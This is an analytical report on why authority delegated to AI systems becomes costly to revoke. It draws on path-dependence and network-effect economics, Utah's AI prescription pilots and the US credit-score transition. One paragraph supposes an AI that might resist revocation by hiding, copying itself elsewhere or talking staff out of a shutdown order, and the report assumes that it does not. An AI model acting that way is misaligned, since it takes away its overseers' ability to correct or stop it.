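# How path dependence and increasing returns make AI authority hard to take back

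## Granting authority to an AI system and taking it back

Organisations now let AI systems decide matters that officials, doctors or managers used to decide. Taking that authority back can be hard, for reasons that may lie outside the AI system itself. Economists and political scientists have long studied similar difficulties under the names of path dependence and increasing returns, in fields as different as the spread of new technologies and the development of health care systems. Their work helps explain when an organisation can still practically reverse its decision to rely on an AI system.

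A *grant of authority* is a decision by a person or institution to let an AI system's outputs settle a class of decisions, either formally or in practice. The outputs settle decisions in practice when, for example, an official has the final say on paper but signs whatever the system proposes. The AI system that holds the authority is the *delegate*. *Revocation* means ending that authority, either by *replacement*, in which another AI system takes over the same decisions, or by *withdrawal*, in which the decisions go back to people or to a procedure without AI. *Reversal cost* is everything lost or spent in revoking a grant, compared with leaving it in place. It includes money for staff and software, delays and mistakes during the changeover, and the loss of any benefits the old system provided.

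News that an organisation has "dropped" an AI system doesn't show whether another model or a person took over its work. For example, either could have replaced Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, when it was removed from US military systems in 2026.

### Utah's prescription pilots

The US state of Utah has published the terms of several grants of authority in unusual detail. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive a state rule for one company to test an AI product under supervision. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign. In medicine, that agency is usually the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

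The first medical grant went to Doctronic, a health technology company. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out the terms. Doctronic may use its AI system to authorise the renewal of a Utah resident's verified prescription, and the Division agrees not to pursue the company for conduct that the licensing laws would otherwise make unlawful. The system may renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not start or change a treatment, or renew prescriptions for controlled substances.

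The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out the phases in which Doctronic's system gains authority. In the first phase, a licensed physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, the physician reviews the renewal soon after the prescription has gone out, and in the third, physicians check a random sample. On the definition above, the system holds little authority in the first phase, unless the physicians approve its proposals out of habit. It holds a good deal of authority in the second, when a reviewer can catch a mistake but can no longer stop the prescription from going out. A licensed physician's name stays on every refill in all three phases, so the signature doesn't show who decided. In May 2026 the pilot was still in its first phase, so most of the planned transfer of authority had not yet happened.

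Other pilots follow the same pattern with different thresholds. For Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric maintenance drugs, the office requires a physician to review the first 250 requests in advance, and the physician and the system must agree on more than 98% of them. The next 1,000 requests are reviewed afterward, and the required agreement rate rises to above 99%. A third company, Nolla Health, has a system that issues first prescriptions rather than renewals, choosing among approved topical treatments for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a first stage of 100 patients, in which a physician approves each prescription. In the second stage, of 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them daily. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026)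 with Nolla limits the permission to twelve months from launch and to the service in the company's proposal.

Ending one of these grants is legally simple. Either the office or Doctronic may terminate their agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the company loses its protection from enforcement. The office says the company has no property right in taking part, and once a pilot ends, the old rule applies again. Doctronic's term ran to October 2026, and any continuation required a new decision, so the authority lapses if nobody acts. Replacing the company would take more work, because each agreement covers one named company and one product, and a successor would need its own agreement.

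On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The state refused the next day, replying that the board's role was advisory, that a physician was still reviewing every refill, and that the AI office kept "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot" if the system missed its safety benchmarks. The refusal is poor evidence that the pilot would have been hard to end, since the state's stated reason for refusing was that the pilot was already safe.

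In the second episode, critics wanted Doctronic to renew a prescription only if it could retrieve the patient's full medical record or the patient accepted a telehealth appointment. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, recommended a softer condition, under which the company must encourage patients to share their records but may still serve those who decline. The staff judged that the stricter rule would add only modest safety, while some patients would lose access. They cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The memorandum was about tightening the pilot, not ending it, but the same patients would lose the service if the state closed the pilot. Their loss is therefore part of the harm of taking the authority back, and the office was already weighing it while physicians still approved every renewal.

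For now, the office could probably withdraw Doctronic's authority to renew prescriptions without much disruption. It has already removed two drugs from the company's list and raised the requirement for entering the second phase from 250 filled prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of medicines. More importantly, the older ways of renewing a prescription still operate. According to the memorandum, clinics work through queues of refill requests, telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber. Patients could turn to these if Doctronic stopped serving them, though they might have to wait.

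The rules for pilots like Nolla's include a plan for withdrawing the system's authority. After a critical failure or a severe adverse event, its independent prescribing pauses at once and physicians go back to reviewing every case. This requires enough physicians to be available that day, which is easy with a few hundred patients.

### The right to revoke and the means to use it

A fictional state agency illustrates what can change as an AI system is granted more authority. The agency receives 4,000 benefit claims a week, and at first 200 caseworkers decide 20 each. It then lets an AI system decide the claims, though letters to claimants still carry the director's signature. By law, the director may switch the system off on a day's notice, for any reason, much as Utah's office may end a pilot.

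In the first month the director can use this power with little disruption, because the caseworkers still work at the agency. Six years later the agency has kept only 20 caseworkers, for unusual cases, and spent the rest of the salaries on other things. It has redesigned its claim form around the data the system needs, and other public bodies have come to rely on receiving its decisions within the hour. The director still has the same legal power, but if the director uses it, the remaining staff can decide only 400 claims a week while 4,000 arrive. After ten weeks, 36,000 claimants are waiting for money, and some of them cannot pay their rent.

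This report assumes that the AI system accepts revocation. When the director orders it to stop, it stops without hiding, copying itself elsewhere or trying to talk the staff out of the order. A system that resisted would create another problem on top of the backlog. Building a system that obeys every shutdown instruction provides only one kind of safety, because the agency might still be unable to manage without the system. A clause that lets an institution revoke authority "at any time" establishes who may decide, but the institution still needs caseworkers to take over the work and money to cover the months in which they catch up.

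Lost human skills and pressure from rivals also make AI authority hard to revoke, but they are separate causes. The benefits agency would face its backlog even if every former caseworker remembered the job perfectly and no other agency used AI.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot Eliza, described the agency's predicament in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In a passage that Carr quoted in *Eliza's World* (2008), Weizenbaum wrote that the computer becomes "an indispensable component of any structure" once people have integrated it so thoroughly that it "can no longer be factored out without fatally impairing the whole structure". He conceded that this was "virtually a tautology", and it is, because calling a part indispensable just means that the whole would fail without it. His statement doesn't help us identify which computers have reached that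 point, how they got there or how long it took.

Weizenbaum still thought the tautology useful as a reminder that bringing computers into a complex activity may be "an irreversible commitment". He also argued that post-war society could have survived without the computer, but that government and business adopted it so eagerly that it soon became essential to the society it had helped to shape. Similarly, the benefits agency managed without an AI system for decades, and it needs the system now because it has been rebuilt around it. Historians would have to judge whether Weizenbaum was right about post-war society, but his claim is the right kind for an inquiry into AI because, unlike the tautology, evidence could show it to be false.

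The technology writer Kevin Kelly answered by replacing "computer" with "printing" in the passage. It reads just as well, and few people regret the printing press. Kelly concluded that a technology's being indispensable and irreversible is not by itself a reason to worry about it. He is right up to a point. Reversal cost includes the benefits people would give up, so an excellent system will have a high reversal cost simply because it is excellent. A high reversal cost becomes a trap only when people would rather have something else.

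### Path dependence and lock-in

Social scientists use "path dependence" in a broad and a narrow sense, which Pierson (2000) compared in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*. In the broad sense, which comes from the historian William Sewell, earlier events affect the possible outcomes of later ones. In an example Pierson borrowed from the sociologist Andrew Abbott, a group that has organised 40% of its potential members is in a very different position if the figure used to be 10% than if it used to be 100%. The broad sense does not imply that a path is hard to leave, and an early step may even provoke a reaction against itself. If the benefits agency's system wrongly refused thousands of claims and an angry legislature then banned automated refusals, the episode would be path dependent in Sewell's sense, even though the wrongful refusals made withdrawal more likely.

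The political scientist Margaret Levi wanted a stricter meaning, with "path dependence" used only where an early choice of direction makes turning back very hard. She compared the process to climbing a tree. A climber can move from one branch to another, and must do so if the branch dies, but tends to follow the branch on which the climb began. Pierson adopted this narrower sense and tied it to increasing returns, a process in which each further use of an option makes it more attractive relative to the others. The economist Brian Arthur modelled this process mathematically.

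For AI authority, it is convenient to start with a broad definition of path dependence as any process in which earlier steps shape which later outcomes are likely or practical. Whether reversal becomes harder along the way, and by what mechanism, must then be established for each grant of authority. Levi's definition would build the answer into the term, much as Weizenbaum's tautology did.

*Lock-in* is a state in which reversal costs keep an arrangement in place although the people concerned would not choose it afresh. As an invented example, suppose that setting up either an office of caseworkers or an AI system from nothing would cost the benefits agency $60 million. The caseworkers would then cost $30 million a year to run, and the AI system $34 million, including the harm from wrong refusals. An agency starting afresh would choose the caseworkers. An agency that already has the AI system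 would have to spend $60 million to save $4 million a year, and would need fifteen years to recover the money. If it plans ten years ahead, it keeps the system. More generally, suppose the alternative is better by *v* a year, the change costs *C*, and the agency looks *T* years ahead. Ignoring interest, lock-in occurs when 0 < *vT* < *C*. If *v* is zero or negative, people keep the system because they prefer it, as they do Kelly's printing press.

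The same figures show why replacement and withdrawal need separate accounts. Suppose a rival supplier offers a system that reads the agency's existing claim files, costs $5 million to install and runs at $32 million a year. The agency switches because it will recover the installation cost in two and a half years. Reusing the claim files keeps the cost of replacement down, but it doesn't reduce the $60 million cost of going back to caseworkers. Because the new system is cheaper to run, going back would now save only $2 million a year, and the agency would need thirty years to recover the $60 million.

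Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" in a different sense. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, call a feature of humanity's long-run future locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before that time and much less afterwards. Human extinction is one of their examples. Their definition doesn't depend on cost or on whether anyone would choose the outcome again. A locked-in feature may also be welcome, and they note that some kinds of stability may be crucial to the long-run survival of liberal democracy. They are also concerned with a far longer period, and their main claim is that institutions run by advanced AI could pursue fixed goals for millions of years. The benefits agency could be stuck with its system for fifteen years, with real harm to its claimants, without narrowing humanity's long-run future.

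## Increasing returns: why reversal gets dearer with each adoption

The fictional benefits agency came to depend on its AI system through its own decisions, but the decisions of other organisations can have the same effect. If hundreds of offices adopt one AI system, its supplier can afford to improve it faster and charge less. Eventually even an office that would have preferred a rival system may choose the popular one. Arthur (1983) built a small mathematical model of this process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*.

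### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outmoded one. Adopters choose one at a time, each when its old equipment wears out. They need working equipment and cannot wait, so each picks the technology with the higher payoff at that time and keeps it permanently. Half of the adopters, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns, meaning that the payoff from each rises with the number of adopters who have already chosen it.

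As an example, let the adopters be government offices and the technologies two AI systems that decide benefit claims. System A is better at simple claims, which make up most of the work in type R offices. System B is better at disputed claims, which type S offices mostly handle. If *nA* and *nB* are the numbers of offices that have already adopted each system, the payoffs, in arbitrary units, might be:

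| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R office | 10 + 0.1*nA* | 6 + 0.1*nB* |
| Type S office | 6 + 0.1*nA* | 10 + 0.1*nB* |

The first type S office gets 10 from B and 6 from A, so it chooses B. Each adoption by which A leads reduces B's 4-unit advantage by 0.1, so a lead of 40 cancels it. When A leads by more than 40, type S offices choose A too. Similarly, type R offices choose B when B leads by more than 40.

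Arthur imagined an observer who knows all the payoffs but not the order in which adopters will arrive. For this observer, the next adopter is equally likely to be R or S, so A's lead follows a random walk, rising or falling by one with equal probability. Once either system leads by 41, both types choose the leader, and every further adoption adds to its lead. The walk is certain to reach one of these two limits, called "absorbing barriers," eventually, and it cannot come back.

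With these payoffs, the walk lasts 1,681 adoptions on average (41 squared). If A reaches its barrier at that point, 861 offices have adopted A and 820 have adopted B, a split of about 51% to 49%. No office will choose B after that, even though market shares this even would look like healthy competition.

### Four results

Arthur compared this process with the textbook case of diminishing returns, in which a technology becomes less attractive as it spreads. Hydroelectric power is an example, because the best dam sites are used first. Under diminishing returns, adopters turn to whichever of two competing technologies has fallen behind, and the two share the market in a predictable way. Increasing returns change the outcome in four ways.

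The outcome may be inefficient even though every adopter chooses sensibly. A table from a later paper by Arthur, which *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) reproduced and criticised, illustrates this. All adopters are alike. Technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 0.1 with each adoption. B's payoff starts at only 4 but rises by 0.3 with each adoption. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A better still for the second, and nobody ever adopts B. If 100 adopters choose A, their payoffs total 1,495. If all of them had chosen B, the total would have been 1,885, although the first 30 would have done worse than they did with A.

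The outcome is also inflexible, meaning that small incentives stop working. Suppose the government wants to bring type S offices back to system B. When A leads by *L* adoptions, a type S office gets 0.1*L* − 4 more from A than from B, so the subsidy has to make up that difference, which is 0.5 at a lead of 45, 6 at a lead of 100 and 96 at a lead of 1,000. To shrink A's lead steadily, the government must also win over type R offices, each of which needs 8 units more. If it pays every new office to take B, bringing the lead down to 40 costs about 420 units from a lead of 100 and about 50,000 from a lead of 1,000. The lead that is ten times as large costs more than a hundred times as much to undo, because the government has to pay more offices and pay each of them more. Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favourite should tilt the process towards it from the start.

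Third, nobody can predict the winner from the payoffs alone. The observer knows that one system will take the market, but in the example each has an even chance. A stronger preference only shifts the odds. If type R offices preferred A by 6 units instead of 4, A's chance of winning would rise to about 60%.

Finally, small events don't average out. Arthur used "small events" to mean anything too fine for the observer's model to capture, such as the week in which an office's old software fails. If payoffs did not depend on past adoptions, an early run of type R offices would hardly matter after thousands of arrivals. With increasing returns, the same run can carry A over its barrier permanently. A technology's popularity is therefore poor evidence that it was the best available. Arthur suggested that steam cars might have matched petrol cars if engineers had developed them as far, and that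 petrol gained its decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two temporarily superior models appeared.

### Where increasing returns come from

Four things commonly increase the returns from a technology as it spreads. The simplest is a large set-up cost, which the supplier can divide among more customers. If a system for deciding benefit claims costs $50 million to build, the supplier must recover $500,000 from each of 100 offices, but only $50,000 from each of 1,000.

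Learning is another source of increasing returns. Engineers improve a technology by seeing it in use, as they did with supersonic aircraft once these had spent time in the air. An AI system's supplier could likewise learn from the decisions that claimants successfully appeal. Coordination is also a source when users benefit from choosing what others have chosen, as drivers do by keeping to the same side of the road. The last source is expectations. An office wants a system that will still have a supplier in ten years, so it picks the one it expects other offices to pick. Arthur noted that such expectations can be self-fulfilling even if people have very little reason for them.

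These gains can shrink as adoption grows. In the set-up example, going from 100 offices to 1,000 saves each office $450,000, but going from 1,000 to 2,000 saves only another $25,000. Arthur acknowledged that if returns level off, both technologies can survive. The 96-unit subsidy therefore depends on the thousandth adoption adding as much value as the first.

### From technologies to grants of authority

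In the example, A and B are both AI systems, so the rising subsidy is a cost of replacing one AI system with another. The cost of withdrawing AI and returning to caseworkers may change differently, depending on how much of the gain from each adoption is specific to one supplier. Suppose that 0.08 of the 0.1 gain comes from things that any AI system can use, such as a standard electronic claim form. With 1,000 offices on A and none on B, a type S office now gets 106 from A and 90 from B, so a subsidy of 16 is enough to make it choose B. Suppose that deciding claims with caseworkers was worth 8 units at the start and is still worth 8. Caseworkers were once only 2 units behind the office's preferred AI system, and they are now 98 behind A. The shared gains have kept the cost of replacement fairly low while making the cost of withdrawal very high. Some of the cost of withdrawal is the value of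 a good system, as Kelly's comparison with the printing press suggests.

Arthur's model leaves out several things that matter for revocation, most importantly that adopters may reconsider. The subsidy in his model is the amount needed to win the next office, whereas revocation requires persuading an office that already has the system and would also have to pay for the move. Arthur also assumed that each technology stays fixed once adopted, so early adopters gain nothing from later ones. But AI suppliers usually update their systems for existing customers, so an office's reversal cost can rise because other offices have signed contracts, even if the office itself does nothing.

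Arthur's suppliers don't set prices strategically either. With the lead of 1,000 in the original example, a real owner of system A could charge a type S office almost 96 units more than B's owner charges and still win the contract. Offices in the model also can't wait, but a real office that still has its caseworkers can put off the choice for a year and see how both systems perform.

### Delegation that spreads while quality falls

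Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapted Arthur's payoff to people who use AI in their work. Hila describes five ways of using it, which range from treating its output as a prompt for one's own reasoning to "instrumental delegation", or accepting the output by default with little checking. Someone who delegates in this last way has granted the system authority in practice. The payoff from delegating is

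*U* = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*,

where *n* is the number of people who delegate, *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take and *r* is what each person gains from every other person who does the same.

The new element is that quality depends on how many people delegate. Hila expects it to decline as delegation spreads, because errors go unnoticed and people lose the ability to judge the AI's output. The paper is inconsistent about when the decline begins. In the text, quality may rise at first and decline only after a threshold, but in the formula it declines from the first adopter.

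Suppose, for illustration, that *C* is 1, *r* is 0.1, and quality starts at 10 and drops by 0.06 with each person who delegates. Once 100 people delegate, quality has fallen to 4, but the payoff has risen from 10 to 14. Each newcomer has more reason to delegate than the one before, even though the work is getting worse. If the effort is halved, so that *C* is 0.5, the payoff falls from 20 to 18 because each lost unit of quality counts double. Delegation reinforces itself only if *r* is larger than the quality lost per adopter divided by *C*. Hila's paper is purely theoretical and does not measure these quantities.

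The equation also covers only one option. Lock-in depends on how the options compare, and Hila gives no matching equation for people who check their AI's work. Hila instead compares the two using a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people each do better by acting selfishly but would both be better off if neither did. Here each person either checks the AI's output or delegates. Hila assumes that each person most prefers to delegate while the other checks, then for both to check, then for both to delegate, and least prefers to check while the other delegates. Both therefore delegate and end up worse off than if both had checked, but this result follows directly from the assumed ranking.

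Part of the pressure in Hila's account comes from competition, because careful users fall behind faster ones, and that would happen even without increasing returns. Hila also thinks the lock-in could be unstable if undetected errors multiply, and that institutions could prevent it with audits and disclosure rules. If the account is right, it matters mainly for withdrawing authority from AI, since an office that accepts AI decisions without reading them can change suppliers and keep accepting them that way.

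### The dispute over inefficient lock-in

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected that Arthur's table of payoffs leaves out the people who would profit from correcting a mistake. A company that owned technology B, for example, could pay the first 20 adopters a total of 63 units to choose B over A, then charge the next 80 up to 948 units in total for the advantage B has by then. Buyers can also look ahead, make agreements with one another or, if they are large enough, switch on their own. The argument applies to AI, because companies own most AI systems and can sell them at a loss to gain customers. But it requires somebody to know how the payoffs will develop. Puffert, an economic historian who surveyed the debate, pointed out that people seldom know this about a new technology, and that Arthur's model suits the cases where they don't.

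Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence to separate harmless persistence from waste. In the first degree, an early choice persists but does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left for life. In the second, the choice was reasonable given what people knew, but it proves regrettable and costly to change. Suppose 200 type R offices adopt system A, and a change in the law then makes every later office type S. A newcomer gets a payoff of 26 from A and 10 from B, so it takes A. It would have got 30 from B if the first 200 offices had chosen B, but they had no reason to. In the third degree, a better arrangement is known and feasible, and its benefits exceed all the costs of getting there, but people still don't adopt it. Liebowitz and Margolis counted only this "remediable" kind as a market failure, and they found no proven example of it in private markets.

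Their best-known target was the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David had argued that QWERTY won because typing schools and manuals happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. According to David, the better layout that August Dvorak introduced in the 1930s could not displace QWERTY. David repeated a claim that retraining a typist paid for itself within ten days, and Arthur mentioned a report that Dvorak's layout was 35% faster.

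Liebowitz and Margolis traced most of the claims for the Dvorak layout to Dvorak's own writings. They found that he had supervised the Navy study that supposedly proved the layout's superiority, and that the study was rigged in its favour. According to Puffert, the ergonomic studies they cited put the layout's advantage at between 2% and 6%, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%. Puffert agreed with them that switching would not repay its cost. But Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's explanation of how QWERTY won, so typists may still have ended up with a slightly worse keyboard. An agency should be similarly careful when the evidence that a rival AI system is better comes from the company selling it.

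David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replied that the three degrees miss the point. David defines a process as path dependent if it cannot shake free of its history, and as locked in if it has entered a state, good or bad, that it will not leave without an outside shock. David also argued that the third degree is nearly empty by definition, because rational people will not stay where they are for long if everyone knows that they would gain from a change, even after paying for the negotiation it takes.

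David's more damaging objection is that Liebowitz and Margolis take the cost of switching as given when they ask whether a change is worth it, though earlier steps on the path may have created much of that cost. If so, the money people spend repairing or living with a poor choice is part of the harm. David drew the cautious lesson that governments should try to keep options open for longer and improve the information available before a market settles on one option, instead of picking winners.

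Britain's coal wagons are a better candidate for remediable waste than the keyboard. British railways carried coal in very small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Liebowitz and Margolis cited research that defended the wagons as an efficient response to British conditions. Puffert described later work by Scott, which found that few customers benefited from small deliveries and that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But the mines owned many of the wagons, and regulation made the railways either carry them at set rates or compensate the owners. The wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both industries. Puffert left open whether this counts as third-degree path dependence, because Scott did not work out whether changing the rules earlier would have been worth the trouble.

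The coal wagons suggest that markets correct mistakes less reliably when rules and divided ownership make changes harder. Liebowitz and Margolis were less confident about decisions outside markets, where nobody can get rich by selling a better solution, though they cited studies of American state laws in which the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard. Still, many grants of authority to AI come from public bodies, where the argument about profit-seeking rivals is weaker. A supplier can offer a benefits agency a better AI system, but few companies would profit from persuading the agency to go back to its own caseworkers.

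### Path dependence without increasing returns

In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) argued that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. Page used imaginary urns of coloured balls. The best known, the Polya urn, starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. Each time someone draws a ball at random, they put it back with another of the same colour. After one maroon draw, the chance of maroon is two in three, and after two it is three in four. As the urn fills, each new ball changes the proportions less, and they can settle anywhere, such as 80% maroon or 37%, depending on the early draws. In Arthur's model, by contrast, every new adopter eventually chooses the same technology.

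Page showed that increasing returns are not sufficient for path dependence by giving both colours increasing returns but making brown's far stronger. Brown then takes over in every run, whatever the early draws. Page thought the car industry had been like this. Steam, electric and petrol cars all became cheaper and more convenient as they spread, but petrol was easy to carry in a can to the farms where many Americans lived. Page wrote that if history could run a million times, petrol would probably win nearly every time. This directly challenges Arthur's account of the same contest. An AI system that dominates its market may likewise have won because it was better, even if it also gained from being popular.

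Page used an urn with four colours to show that path dependence does not require increasing returns. Drawing a red ball adds a maroon one and drawing a maroon ball adds a red one, while green and brown are paired in the same way. Each draw makes the same colour less likely next time, so no colour has increasing returns. The urn may still end up mostly red and maroon, or mostly green and brown, depending on the early draws. This result depends on treating the paired colours as separate options, because counting each pair as one colour turns the urn back into Polya's. The example is still useful in practice because an AI system and the electronic claim form designed for it are separate purchases, and each can make the other more likely.

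Page also stressed that one choice can make others more difficult. An oil boom, for instance, can destroy the incentive to develop other industries. In Page's models, such negative effects made path dependence hard to avoid, whereas purely positive effects between projects did not by themselves prevent a decision-maker from reaching the best result. The benefits agency created a negative effect when it spent its caseworkers' salaries on other things. That would have made going back expensive even if no other office in the country had adopted the same AI system.

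Page's distinction between short-run and long-run effects also helps test claims of lock-in. Suppose someone drawing balls from an urn always adds one of the opposite colour to the ball drawn. Each draw affects the next, but the urn always ends up close to half and half. If public anger over AI errors leads an agency to hire caseworkers, and later backlogs lead it to use AI again, its current arrangement will depend on recent events, but the long-run balance between caseworkers and AI may not.

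### A test for harmful persistence

The dispute suggests asking whether any lasting grant of authority has a known better alternative that would repay the cost of switching. The gain *vT* over the planning period must exceed the switching cost *C*. The answer can differ between replacing an AI system and withdrawing its authority. On the benefits agency's figures and a ten-year plan, moving to the rival AI system would repay the switching cost, but going back to caseworkers would not.

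If nobody can name a better arrangement, the system may have lasted only because it is worth keeping. If a better one exists but the gain would not justify switching, the agency is locked in, and its best course for now is to stay. If the gain would justify switching and the agency still does not move, something else is holding the system in place, such as a contract, a regulation or an official who benefits from it.

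The result depends on the planning period. Going back from the original system to caseworkers would cost $60 million and save $80 million over twenty years. A director who expects to leave in three years may see no reason to start, although many claimants will depend on the agency for longer.

David's objection also affects how to read a failed test. Before the benefits agency adopted its AI system, it had 200 caseworkers, and keeping them required no new office. The $60 million is therefore a result of the grant. The test can show that the agency should keep the system today, but not that adopting it was right. Judging that requires knowing what the agency could have foreseen about the cost of going back.

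Switching may also be worthwhile for an office only if other offices switch too. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (Shalizi, 1995) separates the cost of obtaining and learning a new technology from the value a user gives up by leaving a popular one. Suppose that 1,000 offices use system A and that, after a change in the law, all of them are type S. With the original payoffs, an office that moves to B alone loses about 96 units. If all 1,000 move together, each gains about 4, so the change is worthwhile if moving costs each office less than that.

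## Network effects: when other people's use makes leaving costly

When an office leaves a popular AI system, the value it loses often comes from a *network effect*, the benefit one user gets when other people use the same system or a compatible one. US mortgage lenders relied on a single credit score for decades partly because of network effects.

### Direct and indirect effects

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) analysed products that become more useful to each user as more people use them. The telephone has a direct network effect, because every new subscriber is another person to call. Indirect effects work through *complements*, things whose value depends on the system. Programmers write more software for a popular computer, so its owners benefit even if they never exchange files with each other. *Systems Competition and Network Effects*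 (Katz and Shapiro, 1994) treated both cases as markets in which people use compatible components together.

An AI system that decides benefit claims could have both effects. If a neighbouring agency uses the same system, it may be able to load the first agency's decisions straight into its own files. If hundreds of agencies use the system, other companies may start selling software to audit its decisions.

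How hard it is to leave a supplier depends more on compatibility than on popularity. Telephone customers can call people who use other companies because the companies connect their networks. Customers still benefit just as much from other people having telephones, but this no longer ties them to one company.

Network effects are also different from competitive pressure. If an agency drops its AI system, neighbouring agencies may no longer be able to read its decisions. A law firm that gives up AI faces competitive pressure, because it may lose clients to a faster firm even if the two firms never exchange a file. A program that translates between file formats would help the agency but not the law firm.

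### Why nobody wants to leave first

Suppose 100 agencies use AI system A and send one another decisions in a format that only A can read. A rival, system B, has a richer format that only B can read. Either system is worth 4 units to an agency working alone. Exchanging decisions with other agencies adds value in proportion to the share of agencies on the same system, to a maximum of 6 units on A and 8 on B. If a share *x* of agencies has moved to B, staying on A is worth 4 + 6(1 − *x*) and moving to B is worth 4 + 8*x*.

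| Share that has left A | Staying pays | Leaving pays | Average over all agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 20% | 8.8 | 5.6 | 8.2 |
| 43% | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 60% | 6.4 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| 100% | 4 | 12 | 12 |

If all the agencies left, each would get 12 units instead of 10, but an agency that left alone would get only about 4. Leaving becomes the better choice for a single agency only once about 43% of the agencies have left. The average payoff stays below 10 until 86% have left, so a slow migration could cancel out years of the later gain.

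Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that the benefits of a shared standard cannot trap an industry in an inferior one if the firms have complete information and identical preferences. Suppose the agencies decide in turn and know all the payoffs. If 99 have left, the last will follow, because it gets 12 units on B and about 4 on A. The agency before it can foresee this, so it will leave too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier agency. The first agency therefore leaves because it knows the rest will follow.

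When information is incomplete, the industry can get stuck. Farrell and Saloner called this "excess inertia". Suppose the first agency thinks that either all the others will follow, with probability *p*, or none will. Leaving is then worth 12*p* + 4(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than the 10 from staying only if *p* is above 75%. If all the agencies want B but each puts the chance of the others following at 70%, all 100 stay with A. An open vote might be enough to get them to switch.

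*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four other ways users can solve the problem: adopting independently, negotiating in a standards body, following a leader, and using either converters or *multi-homing*, which means using several systems at once. An imperfect converter can be enough. If it preserved 80% of the value of contact with agencies still on A, the first agency to leave would get 4 + 0.8 × 8, or 10.4 units, and would have no reason to wait.

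If the agencies look only at current payoffs, a sponsor could also compensate each early leaver for its loss until 43 have left. This would cost about 130 units, while the 100 agencies together would gain 200.

### A shared score in the US mortgage market

Mortgage lenders in the United States have relied on one shared algorithm for decades. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy home loans from lenders, bundle them into securities and guarantee investors against default. When a borrower had a credit score, the companies required it to come from one model, Classic FICO, which turns a person's credit history into a number between 300 and 850. Classic FICO is far simpler than a modern AI system, but it held authority in the same sense. Its score determined whether a borrower met the minimum for some kinds of loan and helped set the upfront fee.

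According to *Credit Score Request for Input* (2017), from the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, mortgage insurers also used the score to set premiums, and investors used it to predict early repayments and defaults. A lender could consult another score for its own purposes, but the two companies would not accept a loan delivered with one. At a 2023 industry convention covered in National Mortgage News' *FHFA, stakeholders struggle to pin down costs in credit score update*, a questioner noted that lenders don't always know who will end up owning a loan when they order the borrower's score. The safest choice is therefore the score that every likely buyer accepts.

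Long use also made Classic FICO more valuable by building up historical data. *The Path Forward for Fair Credit Scoring Competition*, published by FICO, the company that makes the score, notes that the market relies on decades of data about what a FICO score means. VantageScore, a rival owned by the three national credit bureaus, uses the same range of numbers, but FHFA warned that a 620 from one model need not mean the same risk as a 620 from the other. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points would not fix this, because the models rank borrowers differently.

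The continued use of Classic FICO was not necessarily harmful. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac tested two newer scores, and FHFA concluded in 2017 that requiring a different score would bring only marginal benefits. FHFA still favoured an update, partly because the newer models gave less weight to medical debts.

### From the 2018 law to late 2026

FHFA planned to choose a new credit score in 2018. It estimated that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would need 12 to 18 months to adopt one, and others in the industry said they would need at least 12 to 24. That year Congress passed a law meant to open the market, which required a formal process for validating new scores. FHFA stopped its own review to write the rules, which delayed the decision. According to FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026), the agency published the final rule in August 2019 and approved two models, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, in October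 2022.

The 2022 plan was for the whole industry to move off Classic FICO together. No lender would have to switch on its own, but everyone had to be ready at the same time. Lenders would have to supply both new scores with every loan, and by late 2023 the target for finishing was the last quarter of 2025.

Nobody could say what the credit score changes would cost. At the 2023 convention, an FHFA adviser told lenders and software suppliers that they knew more about reducing the costs than the agency did. A manager at one supplier, ICE Mortgage Technology, counted at least 30 connections with partners that needed updating. The ABA Banking Journal reported that the American Bankers Association and more than 15 trade groups complained of "significant costs and immense operational complexity". In January 2025, FHFA replaced the deadline with a date to be determined. *Mortgage Industry Revives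 Criticism of Credit Score Changes* (Hollier, 2025) reports that trade groups were still asking for a cost-benefit analysis that March.

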